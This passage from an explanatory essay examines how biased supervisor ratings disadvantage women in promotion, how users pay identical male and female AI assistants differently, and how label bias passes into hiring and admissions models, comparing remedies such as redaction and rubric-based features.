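Many large employers use the grid, and personnel software from companies such as Workday and SAP includes it. University committees make similar judgements without a grid. Benson and colleagues give the example of a committee member who says of a candidate, "I think she is better than her dissertation".

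The table shows approximately how many people out of every 1,000 men and 1,000 women received each rating.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Performance 1 (low) | 70 | 55 |
| Performance 2 | 700 | 700 |
| Performance 3 (high) | 230 | 245 |
| Potential 1 (low) | 600 | 665 |
| Potential 2 | 350 | 300 |
| Potential 3 (high) | 50 | 35 |

Supervisors rated women slightly above men for performance and clearly below them for potential. A general tendency to mark women down would have lowered both ratings. Women were also a third more likely than men to receive the highest rating for performance and the lowest for potential. Managers sometimes call employees with this combination workhorses.

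Potential ratings predicted promotion more strongly than performance ratings did. Moving from 2 to 3 on potential was associated with a rise of 9.0 percentage points in the yearly chance of promotion, compared with 3.2 points for the same step on performance. In a typical year the company promoted 12.6 per cent of the men and 11.0 per cent of the women. The gap widened when Benson and colleagues compared men and women with the same performance ratings, because women had higher performance ratings on average. It shrank by 53 per cent, from 1.64 points to about 0.8, when they compared men and women with the same potential ratings.

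The share of the gender gap in promotions that potential ratings explain depends on what else the comparison takes into account. When Benson and colleagues also adjusted for performance, age, length of service, race and location, potential ratings explained a third of the remaining gap. Some of the rest may come from women being less likely to seek or accept promotion, although they may hold back because they expect to be turned down.

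A one-step increase in either rating raised men's and women's chances of promotion by similar amounts. Much of the promotion gap therefore arose when supervisors filled in the grid, before anyone used it to decide promotions. An auditor who checked only whether the company treated equal ratings equally would have missed that part of the gap.

Small yearly differences can add up over a career. Women held 56 per cent of entry-level jobs in the stores, but 48 per cent of department manager, 35 per cent of store manager and 14 per cent of district manager posts. Differences in job level accounted for about 70 per cent of the pay gap between men and women on the management track. The company does not seem to have been unusually bad. Benson and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) compares it with a national survey of full-time managers. Women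 made up 29 per cent of the best-paid tenth at the company and 19 per cent nationally.

### Whether women really had less potential

The lower ratings would not be biased if the women really had less potential. Nobody recorded true potential, so Benson and colleagues measured it by each employee's performance rating a year later. Among men and women with the same current ratings for performance and potential, the women received higher performance ratings the following year, whether they had stayed in the same job or been promoted.

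Even after women had outperformed men with the same potential rating, supervisors again gave the women lower potential ratings in the next round. The employers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changed their offers once they learned the true averages. The supervisors may never have compared their ratings with later performance, or they may have had reasons for the ratings that better information would not change.

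Benson and colleagues also compared men and women who had narrowly won promotion. The number of openings varied over time and between roles, and when there were more, the company promoted people it would otherwise have passed over. If it had held men and women to the same standard, these borderline men and women should have performed about equally well afterwards. The women performed better, which suggests that they had been held to a higher standard.

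These tests rely on the next year's performance rating, which is also a supervisor's opinion, so supervisors might have inflated women's ratings to make up for their low potential ratings. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely, since the women never saw their ratings and so could not take comfort from them. High performance ratings also raised women's chances of promotion as much as men's, which would be surprising if everyone knew that women's ratings were inflated. Sales figures are the best check because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. They exist for only some of the sales staff, but in that group the women outperformed the men.

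Women were less likely than men to leave the company, so supervisors would have been mistaken if they expected women to leave and so thought even a very good performer might contribute less in the long run. Women took leaves of absence more often than men, but too rarely to explain the gap. Weak male performers were especially likely to quit, which raised the average performance of the men who remained and made the test harder for women to pass.

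The company's data do not include promotions that employees turned down, so the gaps may partly reflect women refusing posts that would have disrupted their family life. But the gaps remained large for promotions that did not require a move, and among older staff, whose children are more likely to have grown up.

Supervisors may also have meant something else by potential, which is harder to rule out. A supervisor thinking about who might run the company in twenty years could rate men higher without predicting anything about next year's performance, and five years of data are not enough to test such a forecast. The forecast would still be a poor basis for the decisions in question, most of which were routine, such as whether to promote an assistant department manager to department manager.

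### Rewards for people who might leave

In a summary of the later published version, accompanying *Data and Code for: "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), Benson and colleagues name strategic retention and stereotyping as two causes of the gap in potential ratings.

Strategic retention means giving someone a good rating to stop them from leaving. Men were more likely than women to quit after missing a promotion, and supervisors correctly judged that men were more likely to leave. Supervisors appear to have given higher ratings for potential to the people they were afraid of losing, who were mostly men.

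This could produce a gender gap without any double standard about assertiveness. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 men and 50 out of 1,000 women tell their supervisors they will leave unless they are promoted, and that the supervisors respond by raising their ratings of each of these employees' potential by one point. The average rating rises by 0.10 for men and 0.05 for women. The supervisors have rewarded the same demand equally, so the interaction between gender and assertiveness is zero.

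Now suppose that 100 women also make the demand, but supervisors give the extra point to only half of them while still giving it to all the men who ask. The averages again rise by 0.10 for men and 0.05 for women, but this time a woman gains on average half as much as a man from the same assertive act, as the claim predicts. Men's average rating would be the same in both companies, and so would women's, so an analyst who did not know who had made demands could not tell the companies apart. The retailer's data don't record who made demands. They include supervisors' estimates of who might leave, but a supervisor can expect someone to leave even if that person has not asked for anything.

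The stereotyping explanation is closer to role congruity theory. A supervisor who thinks of leaders as masculine could find it harder to picture a woman in charge, however good her results. Benson and colleagues cite an experiment by Player and colleagues (2019) in which participants read otherwise identical CVs and predicted greater leadership potential for the men. Differences in the candidates' records cannot explain that result. But the experiment measured what participants expected of candidates they had not seen assert themselves, so it is evidence of descriptive stereotypes, not of a penalty for assertiveness.

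A study of passion at work tested more directly how observers interpret the same conduct in men and women. According to the abstract in National Affairs' *Her opportunities*, the researchers examined who entered programmes for "high-potential" staff, using a real talent review with 796 cases and an experiment in which 1,366 people watched trained actors on video. Observers drew different conclusions from passion in men and in women, in ways that favoured men. The researchers distinguish this from backlash because the bias came from the credit men received and did not depend on disapproval of women. Passion is different from assertiveness, but the result illustrates how a gap in ratings of potential can come from overrating men. If so, a company that raised every woman's rating to match would be inflating women's ratings too.

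### Changing the rater or the form

Companies often try to reduce such gaps by changing who does the rating. At the retailer, the gaps in potential ratings, promotion and pay were smaller under female managers. But female managers also rated everyone's potential lower, either because they were stricter or because they had weaker teams. Managers who were themselves rated highest gave higher potential ratings overall, but with a larger gap between men and women. Women were therefore not clearly better off under either kind of manager.

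Benson and colleagues also calculated that if the company ignored both potential ratings and sex when choosing whom to promote, the promotion gap would nearly close, but the people promoted would perform less well on average. Although biased, the potential ratings did predict later performance. Employees with a high potential rating scored 0.17 points (about a quarter of a standard deviation) higher on performance a year later than those with a low one, and potential ratings still predicted performance among people with equal current performance ratings.

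Keeping the potential ratings but raising those of women who had the top performance rating worked better. It closed the promotion gap and increased the predicted performance of the people promoted. It might not work for long, since managers who knew the company would raise women's ratings could lower them in advance. Both calculations also use later performance ratings to judge who was worth promoting, so any bias in those ratings would affect the results.

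Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) found that changing a rating scale from ten points to six altered the gender gap in ratings. This could happen without any change in the behaviour of the people being rated. If evaluators thought equally well of a man and a woman but were reluctant to give a woman a perfect score, they might give him a 10 and her a 9 on the longer scale, but give both of them a 6 on the shorter one.

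A smaller gap is not always more accurate, however, because a short scale can also hide a real difference. If a woman deserved a 10 and a man a 9, but both got a 6 on a shorter scale, the ratings would no longer show that she did better. Comparing the gap before and after the change shows that the form affects the ratings, but the employer or university would need another measure of performance to find out which form is better.

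A developer choosing a label for a model therefore has to consider what the form measures as well as who filled it in. At the retailer, a developer could have chosen performance ratings, which slightly favoured women, or potential ratings, which favoured men, even though the same supervisors gave both on the same day.

### Identical assistants with different pay

People also rate AI assistants, and developers can use those ratings to train later versions. Assistants have an advantage over employees as research subjects, because two of them can run on exactly the same software.

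Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick and colleagues at the University of Zurich and SKEMA Business School ran an experiment with 189 knowledge workers. Participants put on virtual reality headsets and discussed workplace problems with four AI assistants: a text chatbot, a desktop robot and two that looked human. All four used the same language model. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, according to Landymore's *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (2026).

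In *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay* (Boran 2026), participants divided up to four Swiss francs between themselves and an AI assistant after each task. They gave an average of 2.96 francs to Johan, the male assistant, and 2.54 to Johanna, the female one, or 14 per cent less. The difference is 10.5 per cent of the four francs on offer, which is close to the widely quoted figure of 10.25 per cent.

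Men and women both paid Johanna less, but they did not trust her significantly less or give her significantly less credit for the work (Tilo, 2026, *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*). They seem to have valued her contribution about as much as the male assistant's and still kept more of the money for themselves. This resembles the pooled experiments on dominance, in which raters thought men and women equally competent but preferred to hire the men. In this study, however, neither assistant was dominant.

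Johan had a male voice and wore jeans and a T-shirt, while Johanna had a female voice and wore a skirt. The study used only one avatar for each sex, so participants could have been responding to a particular voice or outfit. They also found Johanna less human-like, although the two avatars had scored similarly in a pilot study. Participants paid the human-like assistants more than the robot, so the researchers could not tell whether Johanna lost money because she seemed female or because she seemed less human. This is harder to interpret because people in earlier research generally found female bots more human-like than male ones, as Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) note in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*.

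Boran notes that the researchers presented the payment as money for developing the AI, so it was not quite a wage either. A participant who gave Johanna less might have thought the other product deserved more investment. Both assistants gave the same kind of answers, so the experiment tests for a gap between male and female assistants, not for a penalty on assertive ones. A researcher could test for that penalty by having each assistant give the same advice once tentatively and once forcefully.

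Other experiments have found that people respond to the gender of an AI system. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025) describes one with 402 participants, who exploited partners labelled female and distrusted partners labelled male. They did so about as much with AI partners as with human ones, though they exploited female-labelled AI more than they exploited women. Since participants distrusted male-labelled partners, a developer cannot assume that a female persona is always treated worse.

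In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) randomly gave teams of three a human or an AI manager, presented as male, female or neither. The manager had to pick the team's best performer. They concluded that people carry their gender bias about human managers over to AI ones. Because choosing one member disappoints the others, this setting is more like Abel's experiment on criticism than the friendly brainstorming with Johan and Johanna.

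Asking raters whether they are biased would not have revealed the gap in payments in the Limerick experiment. Of the 34 participants the researchers interviewed, 30 said they would trust and reward an assistant equally whatever its gender. Trust scores showed no significant gap between Johan and Johanna, but payments showed a clear one, so a developer who used the payments as labels would have trained a model on that gap. Removing the avatar and voice might reduce the problem, but Bazazi and colleagues point out that users often attribute a gender to systems such as ChatGPT even without any cue in the design.

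## How biased ratings pass into a model trained on them

A model trained on ratings can reproduce a bias against women only if something in its input distinguishes women from men. Developers usually leave out the applicant's sex, but CVs, essays and reference letters contain many clues to it. Isley and colleagues worked out how much of such a bias a model reproduces, first in theory and then in a test on real university applications.

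### An audit of the model's scores

Their measure borrows the logic of a correspondence experiment. They write a male and a female version of each application and have the model score both. The model's bias is the average change in the score when an application goes from female to male:

bias(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

Here X is an application, T(X, m) and T(X, f) are its male and female versions, h is the model's score, and E is the average over all applications. A positive number means the model favours men.

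Suppose that each recorded rating is the true quality plus an error, B, and that B depends on the applicant's sex and nothing else. The model has no direct information about B. It can predict B only from how likely the applicant is to be a man, so in effect it adds a bonus to each score in proportion to how male the application looks. Isley and colleagues prove that the bias of a model trained on the ratings is then the sum of two parts. The first is the baseline bias, which the model would have had even if it had learned from true quality. The second is men's average advantage in the ratings multiplied by how well the features reveal sex. In symbols,

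bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | m] − E[B | f]) × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))]

where ν is the model trained on the recorded ratings, μ is the model trained on true quality, and π is the probability, judging by the features, that the applicant is a man. If the features reveal nothing about sex, the last factor is 0 and none of the label bias gets through. If they reveal it perfectly, the factor is 1 and all of it does. The bonus depends on how the application looks, so a man whose application resembles a typical woman's gets less of it.

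### The test on 1,112 applications

Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as true quality, then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by random amounts averaging b, which gave men an average advantage of 2b.

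The researchers converted each applicant's CV, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. They left out sex and other explicit demographic details and fitted a linear model to about 1,000 of these numbers. They used language models to write the male and female versions by changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and the names of single-sex organisations.

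A model could predict an applicant's sex from the embeddings almost perfectly. Its AUC was 99.6 per cent, which means that, given a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Rewriting an application from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average.

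The baseline bias was −0.64, so the model slightly favoured women when it learned from the original scores, though the margin of error was 0.56. For b = 1, the formula gives

−0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18

An applicant would therefore gain 1.18 points by appearing male. When b is about 0.35, the two parts cancel out, and an auditor would find no bias in the model even though the ratings favoured men by 0.7 points.

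The researchers then admitted the 20 per cent of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b rose, the share of women among them fell steeply, reaching almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women. A bias of 2.5 is extreme, since it gives men a 5-point advantage when most applicants' scores fall within a 7-point range. If that range covers about 95 per cent of applicants, 5 points is nearly three standard deviations. The pooled experiments on dominant women found a much smaller hiring penalty of 0.58 standard deviations.

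The researchers added the bias themselves, which let them vary its size. They found no clear sign of bias in the original scores. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, a difference that chance could explain. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of work at Facebook, notes that researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The admissions experiment measures how much of a known bias passes into the model, but not how large the bias is in ordinary ratings.

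### How a CV reveals sex

The master's applications were long and personal, but ordinary CVs also contain many proxies for sex. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 CVs sent to eight American IT firms. They paired men and women with similar skills, experience and education, so that a model couldn't identify women by their occupations. Then they removed clues to sex step by step.

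| Text given to the model | AUC for predicting sex |
|---|---|
| Full CV | 0.85 |
| Without names, email addresses and links | 0.78 |
| Also without words such as "waitress" | 0.75 |
| Also without hobbies | 0.75 |
| The same text, with a more advanced language model | 0.82 |

The more advanced model recovered much of what the deletions had hidden, probably because it could use context and style as well as single words. Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the thousands of terms this model relied on most. They could lower the AUC to about 0.7 before a second model, which predicted callbacks, began to perform worse. But they did not retrain the sex-prediction model after each deletion. A model trained on the shortened CVs might have found other clues, so 0.7 probably understates how much information about sex was left.

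Some of these clues are assertive words. In Emory Goizueta Business School's interview *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes* (2024), Prasanna Parasurama says that men use more agentic words in their CVs, while women use more words about emotions and attitudes. In the IT study, the words that best identified men included "competed", "surpassed" and "aggressively", and those that best identified women included "volunteered" and "collaboratively". An exception was "independently", which pointed to a woman.

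Assertive language can raise a woman's predicted score even when the ratings are biased against women. Suppose that raters give every man an extra point, however he writes, and that men make up 60 per cent of the applicants who write assertively and 40 per cent of the rest. A model trained on these ratings and given only the applicants' writing style will predict scores 0.2 points higher for assertive writing, because assertive writers are more likely to be men. A woman who writes assertively will get those 0.2 points as well.

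### A penalty that falls only on assertive women

The formula of Isley and colleagues assumes that the error in a rating depends on sex alone. It therefore does not cover a double standard that penalises assertive women, because that penalty depends on both their sex and their conduct. The simplest case, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what changes.

Suppose that assertiveness truly adds 1.0 point to anyone's quality. Raters give assertive men the full 1.0 and assertive women only 0.4, and they rate unassertive men and women alike. Let p be the share of women among assertive people. A model that knows who is assertive but has no information about sex will learn the average credit:

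1.0 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = 1 − 0.6p

If raters correctly give men 1 point for assertiveness but give equally assertive women only 0.4, a model that is not told anyone's sex learns the average. When half of the assertive people are women, it gives each assertive person 0.7 points, and when 30 per cent are, it gives 0.82. In the first case, assertive women gain 0.3 points over their biased ratings, but they and assertive men are both rated 0.3 points too low, so hiding sex from the model has moved half of the penalty from women to men.

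If women hold back because they expect a penalty, p falls and the model's credit for assertiveness gets closer to the men's 1.0. That makes the model more accurate in this example. But if assertiveness were really worth 0.4 and the raters had overrated the men, the same change would make the model less accurate. One cannot tell from the ratings alone which is the case.

Proxies for sex bring the penalty back. If the model's features imply that an assertive applicant has probability q of being a woman, the model gives the applicant a credit of 1 − 0.6q. The table assumes equal numbers of assertive men and women. In its middle row, a proxy such as writing style indicates the correct sex for 75 per cent of each sex.

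| Information about sex | Credit for an assertive man | Credit for an assertive woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Proxy correct 75 per cent of the time | 0.775 | 0.625 | 0.15 |
| Perfect proxies | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The model applies the full penalty to women when the proxies for sex are perfect, even though it was not given data on sex, and a quarter of the gap remains with the weaker proxy.

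These figures apply to a model that can learn a different value of assertiveness for each sex. A simple additive model can't, because it adds a fixed amount for being assertive and subtracts a fixed amount for being a woman. If it were fitted to equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant and given their sex, it would score assertive men at 0.85, assertive women at 0.55, unassertive men at 0.15 and unassertive women at −0.15. The raters had given both unassertive groups 0. Their penalty for assertive women has become a smaller penalty for all women, including the unassertive women they had treated fairly.

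An auditor who measured only the average change in score could also miss most of the problem. If 20 per cent of applicants are assertive and the model imposes the full penalty, changing the applicants from female to male raises scores by only 0.12 on average, although each assertive woman scores 0.6 lower because of the penalty. To detect the interaction between gender and assertiveness, the auditor would need assertive and unassertive versions of each application as well as male and female ones.

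### Why leaving information out can help

Adding a feature to a model can make its predictions worse when the label is biased, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often give a model all the data they have, assuming that useless information does no harm. Suppose a developer adds a feature Z to a set of features X, and the model is linear in Z. Its predictions of true quality get worse if, among people with the same X, Z is related to the recorded label and to true quality in opposite directions, or is related to the label but not to true quality.

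Their main example is arrest records. Suppose two people have been arrested equally often, but one lives where the police make more arrests. That person has probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests partly from neighbourhood will wrongly treat that person as more dangerous.

The retailer that Benson, Li and Shue studied seems to fit the same pattern. Women performed better over the following year than men who had received the same ratings, yet supervisors kept giving the women lower ratings for potential. If a model used current ratings to predict next year's potential rating, adding sex as an input would lower women's predicted scores, even though their later performance suggests it should raise them.

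Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on health records, where they had a measure of true need. Hospitals use predicted medical costs to pick patients for extra care, although cost is only a proxy for need. The researchers trained one model on 150 features and another on the 128 that remained after they removed past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tested, the model with fewer features picked more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

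In the assertiveness example, sex has no relation to true quality, so leaving it out of the model should help, and it does reduce the average squared error. Suppose again that half of the assertive people are women. A model given each person's sex scores assertive men correctly and assertive women 0.6 too low. Without that information, it scores both 0.3 too low. The average error is the same, but the average squared error halves, from 0.18 to 0.09, because one large error becomes two small ones. This does not settle whether the second model is fairer, since assertive men now lose points that they deserved.

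The rule is hard to apply because it depends on how a feature relates to true quality, which the developer usually can't observe. More information does help when the errors in the ratings are random and unrelated to any feature, as when a rater is careless. So the developer has to judge from other evidence what kind of error the ratings contain.

Standard testing will not show whether a model has learned the bias, because developers normally check it against held-out ratings that have the same bias. In the admissions test, the models using embeddings predicted the biased scores better than a model without them, but predicted the original scores worse. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which a network without information about sex was fairer but fitted the biased scores less well. In both cases, a developer who chose the model with the smallest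 error on the biased scores would have picked a biased model.

### Four ways of removing the bias

Isley and colleagues compared four remedies on the master's applications.

Redaction means deleting or neutralising signs of sex before the model processes the text, for example by replacing "she" with "they". A model given redacted text always passes the audit, because the audit changes only the signs that redaction removes, and the male and female versions become identical. But Isley and colleagues could still predict sex from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3 per cent. The model could therefore still penalise women through subtler clues, and the audit would not detect it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, found much the same with nine embedding models and 24,000 synthetic CVs. After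 removing names, pronouns and titles, they could still predict sex correctly for 74.5 to 80.2 per cent of applicants, against 50 per cent for guessing. At that accuracy, the penalty in the example above would shrink but not disappear.

Orthogonalisation changes the numbers that represent the text, not the text itself, so that they can no longer be used to predict sex. If it worked perfectly, the share of women among those admitted would equal their share of applicants. This is a drawback where women are better qualified on average, because the method removes that advantage along with the bias. In the admissions test, orthogonalised models selected a class with lower true scores than the best method did, and the audit still found moderate bias in them.

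Other researchers have reported better results with a related technique called adversarial training. A second model is trained to predict sex from the first model's internal numbers, and developers adjust the first model until the second fails. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) trained CV-scoring models on scores biased against women. They found that adversarial training and deleting words that reveal sex each kept the models from reproducing the bias. In *FairCVtest Demo* (2020), removing sensitive information from the numbers that represented applicants' faces cut the gap between the proportions of men and women selected from 54 percentage points to zero.

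The data may explain the disagreement. These experiments used the same kind of synthetic CVs as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, whose creators calculated the unbiased scores without regard to sex, so selecting men and women at equal rates was close to correct. A developer can't assume this of a real applicant pool. Even with the synthetic data, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that adversarial training helped mainly when the biographies still contained names and pronouns, and they recommend it in addition to redaction.

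Making men and women equal as groups can also leave a bias within each group. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in algorithms that already had fairness constraints. According to UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases*, an adjusted algorithm recruiting for a male-dominated field may still favour people who resemble masculine stereotypes. This might benefit a woman who writes assertively, at the expense of women and men who do not.

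Marginalisation averages the model's scores for the male and female versions of each application, so it also passes the audit by design. With equal weights and perfect proxies, an assertive applicant in the example above would get (1.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, the same as in the blind model. A developer who knew that the men's ratings were accurate could put all the weight on the male version and give every assertive applicant the correct 1.0. If the men had been overrated, the same weighting would overrate both men and women.

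In the admissions test, marginalised models admitted far fewer women and a much less academically prepared class than the best method. Isley and colleagues attribute this to the baseline bias. The embeddings seem to have missed some qualifications that women in this pool had more often, so signs of being a woman served as a proxy for them. Marginalisation cancelled the effect of those signs, which took away credit the women had earned.

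### Rubric features

Isley and colleagues' own proposal, the fourth method, starts from what the employer or university wants to know. They worked with the programme's admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors, the clarity of the essays and the strength of the references. A language model scored every applicant on each measure, and the prediction model used those scores instead of the embeddings. This is a practical way to follow Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' advice to leave features out.

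Sex was hard to predict from the rubric scores, with an AUC of 61.7 per cent. The audit found almost no bias in the resulting model, no matter how much bias the researchers had added to the ratings. At every level of added bias, this method produced the most balanced admitted class of any method, and the one with the highest true scores.

The test suited rubrics well because the researchers built theirs from the guide the officers had used to score the applications, so it captured what went into the scores. Isley and colleagues also checked a more independent outcome, the first-year grades in quantitative courses of students who enrolled in 2024. Rubric models again selected stronger students than models using embeddings did. Few employers have such a detailed scoring guide, and an employer who rates people on general impressions would first have to work out what the ratings should measure.

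The result most relevant to assertive behaviour comes from a variation in which the added bias rewarded a trait instead of a sex. Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric model still passed the audit and admitted more women than the model using embeddings. But the true quality of its admitted class fell as the bias grew, eventually below that of the embedding model's class. The rubric included the applicant's degree subject, so the model could learn directly to favour those three subjects.

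The same would happen with any rubric item that measures assertiveness, such as leadership or drive. In the example above, a rubric model trained without data on applicants' sex would learn a weight of 0.7 points for the item. Deleting the item would remove all credit for assertiveness, unless other items were related to it. The developer could set the weight by hand, but would then have to decide what assertiveness is worth without relying on the ratings.

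Bias can also enter through the documents. Of the 396 measures, 39 came from letters of recommendation. If a referee calls a woman abrasive for conduct they would call confident in a man, the language model will record a weaker reference for her, and changing her name and pronouns won't remove the bias.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known case of a hiring model that penalised women is an experimental tool at Amazon. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on anonymous interviews with five people familiar with the work. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models drew on about 50,000 terms from CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men, and rated candidates from one to five stars.

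By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool did not treat men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral towards these terms but could not be sure that the models would not find other ways to discriminate. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

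The usual explanation for the bias in Amazon's hiring models is that they learned from a mostly male workforce. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool which looks for CVs resembling those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Whether this explains the bias depends on what the models were trained to predict. If Amazon gave them only the CVs of successful candidates and had them look for similar ones, Goodman is right, even if the company had hired fairly. If they instead compared successful with unsuccessful applicants, a shortage of women would not be enough by itself to cause the bias. If 80 per cent of applicants and 80 per cent of those hired were men, for example, men and women would have had the same chance of success, and a model would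 have had no basis for marking down the word "women's" unless it was correlated with something else that affected hiring.

Isley and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have lacked information relevant to the job. If male applicants more often had some useful experience that the models' terms did not capture, the models would have used signs of being a man as a proxy for it. They would then have penalised the word "women's" even if every past decision had been fair. The same mechanism could explain why the admissions model favoured women when it learned from the original scores. Amazon has not published the data needed to decide between these explanations. One test would be to give the models the missing information and see whether the penalty disappeared. If it did not, biased decisions would be the more likely cause.

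According to Dastin, the tool also often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random. Some of the weights may have been due to chance, because there were 50,000 terms and few women in the data.

The evidence from the Amazon case does not show bias against assertive women, though people sometimes cite it as an example. One of Dastin's sources said that the tool favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". It therefore rewarded forceful wording, as a model will when such wording indicates a male applicant. A woman who used those verbs may have gained as much from them as a man did. To find a double standard, Amazon would have had to compare how these verbs affected men's and women's scores, and Dastin reports no such comparison.

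## When training on past decisions weakens or reverses the bias

Employers usually know how well people work only if they hired them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can change the size and even the direction of the bias that a model learns from past decisions. Isley and colleagues avoided this problem in their admissions test because they had a score for every applicant. Their result fits the saying "bias in, bias out", which means that a model trained on biased decisions will repeat the bias.

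An employer can train a model to predict who was hired, how supervisors rated the people hired, or those people's measured results, such as sales. If managers are biased against women, their hiring decisions reflect that bias directly. The bias affects the sales data only through who was hired. Supervisors' ratings can be distorted both by who was hired and by the supervisors' own bias.

### A higher bar for women

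Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show mathematically how a model can favour the group that managers discriminated against. Suppose a manager sees each applicant's CV and also something the records omit, such as how the applicant came across in conversation. He uses both to estimate how productive the applicant would be, and hires anyone whose estimate is above a minimum. If he dislikes employing women, he sets a higher minimum for them. A woman with the same CV as a man needs better unrecorded qualities to get the job, so among employees with the same CV, the women are more productive on average. A model trained on employees' productivity has no data on the unrecorded qualities, so it predicts higher productivity for a woman than for a man with the same CV.

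For women with a given CV, x, the model predicts

E[Y | x, hired] = μ(x) + E[U | U ≥ c + τ − μ(x)]

where Y is productivity and μ(x) is its average among all women who apply with that CV. U is how far the manager's estimate for a particular woman differs from that average, c is the minimum for men, and τ is the extra amount he demands of women. Raising τ removes the least promising women from the last average, so the prediction for women rises or stays the same.

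In an invented example, men and women apply with identical CVs. Each applicant's performance at work would be 3 + u, where u is an unrecorded quality that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The manager hires all the men but only the women with u = 1. Supervisors then rate the men accurately and mark every woman down by 0.6.

| Average | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality of all applicants | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
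| Share of applicants hired | 100% | 50% | −50 points |
| Achievement of those hired | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Rating of those hired | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Achievement, counting those not hired as 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

A model trained on hiring decisions would favour men, and one trained on achievement would favour women. A model trained on ratings would favour men by only 0.1, because the higher hiring bar for women offsets 0.5 of the 0.6 penalty in their ratings. An auditor who looked only at the ratings would find this small gap, although the manager had turned away half the women and the supervisors had marked down the rest. If the penalty were 0.3, the model trained on ratings would favour women by 0.2.

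In the last row, the developer fills in missing outcomes with zeros. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model trained on these labels inherits the manager's bias, as it would if trained on the hiring decisions themselves.

A model that favours women in this way overestimates them on average. It predicts 4.0 for every woman, but if the employer hired all the women, they would average 3.5. The theorem compares a model trained on the decisions of more biased managers with one trained on the decisions of less biased managers. It does not imply that women will always score above men, who may have other advantages in the data.

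If the manager sets the higher bar only for assertive women, they would outperform assertive men by 0.5 in the records, while unassertive men and women would perform equally. An analyst might conclude that assertiveness makes women more productive, when the gap exists only because the manager rejected the weaker assertive women.

### What the reversal depends on

The reversal occurs only if the manager knows something about applicants' quality that the records omit. If he judges women by their CVs alone, or rejects half of them at random, the women he hires are no better than others with the same CV, and a model trained on their achievements will not favour them. Random errors in his judgement do not prevent the reversal if they are unrelated to quality and follow a suitable distribution. But Rambachan and Roth assume that he dislikes employing women, and note that stereotypes, or less accurate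 judgements about one group, could lead to different results.

At the retailer that Benson, Li and Shue studied, women who narrowly won promotion later performed better than men who narrowly won it, which is some evidence that the women had to meet a higher standard. In occupations where employers favour women, however, the men they hire may be the stronger group, so a model trained on achievement could favour men.

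The model must also be able to tell men from women, which is usually possible from a detailed CV. If it can't, men may benefit more than women. Suppose that 80 men and 20 women apply in assertive language, and that the manager sets the higher bar only for these women. He hires all 80 men, whose results average 3.5, and 10 women, whose results average 4.0. A model that sees only the wording will predict 3.56 for every assertive applicant and 3.5 for everyone else. If men write assertively more often than women, the women's strong results will raise the average prediction for men more than for women.

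Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They simulated officers with different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians by discarding some of the searches, and they withheld the officers' reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model trained on whether officers had searched someone placed more of them there. The test confirms that the reversal can occur in realistic data, but because they created the bias themselves, it does not show how often employers' records contain bias of this kind.

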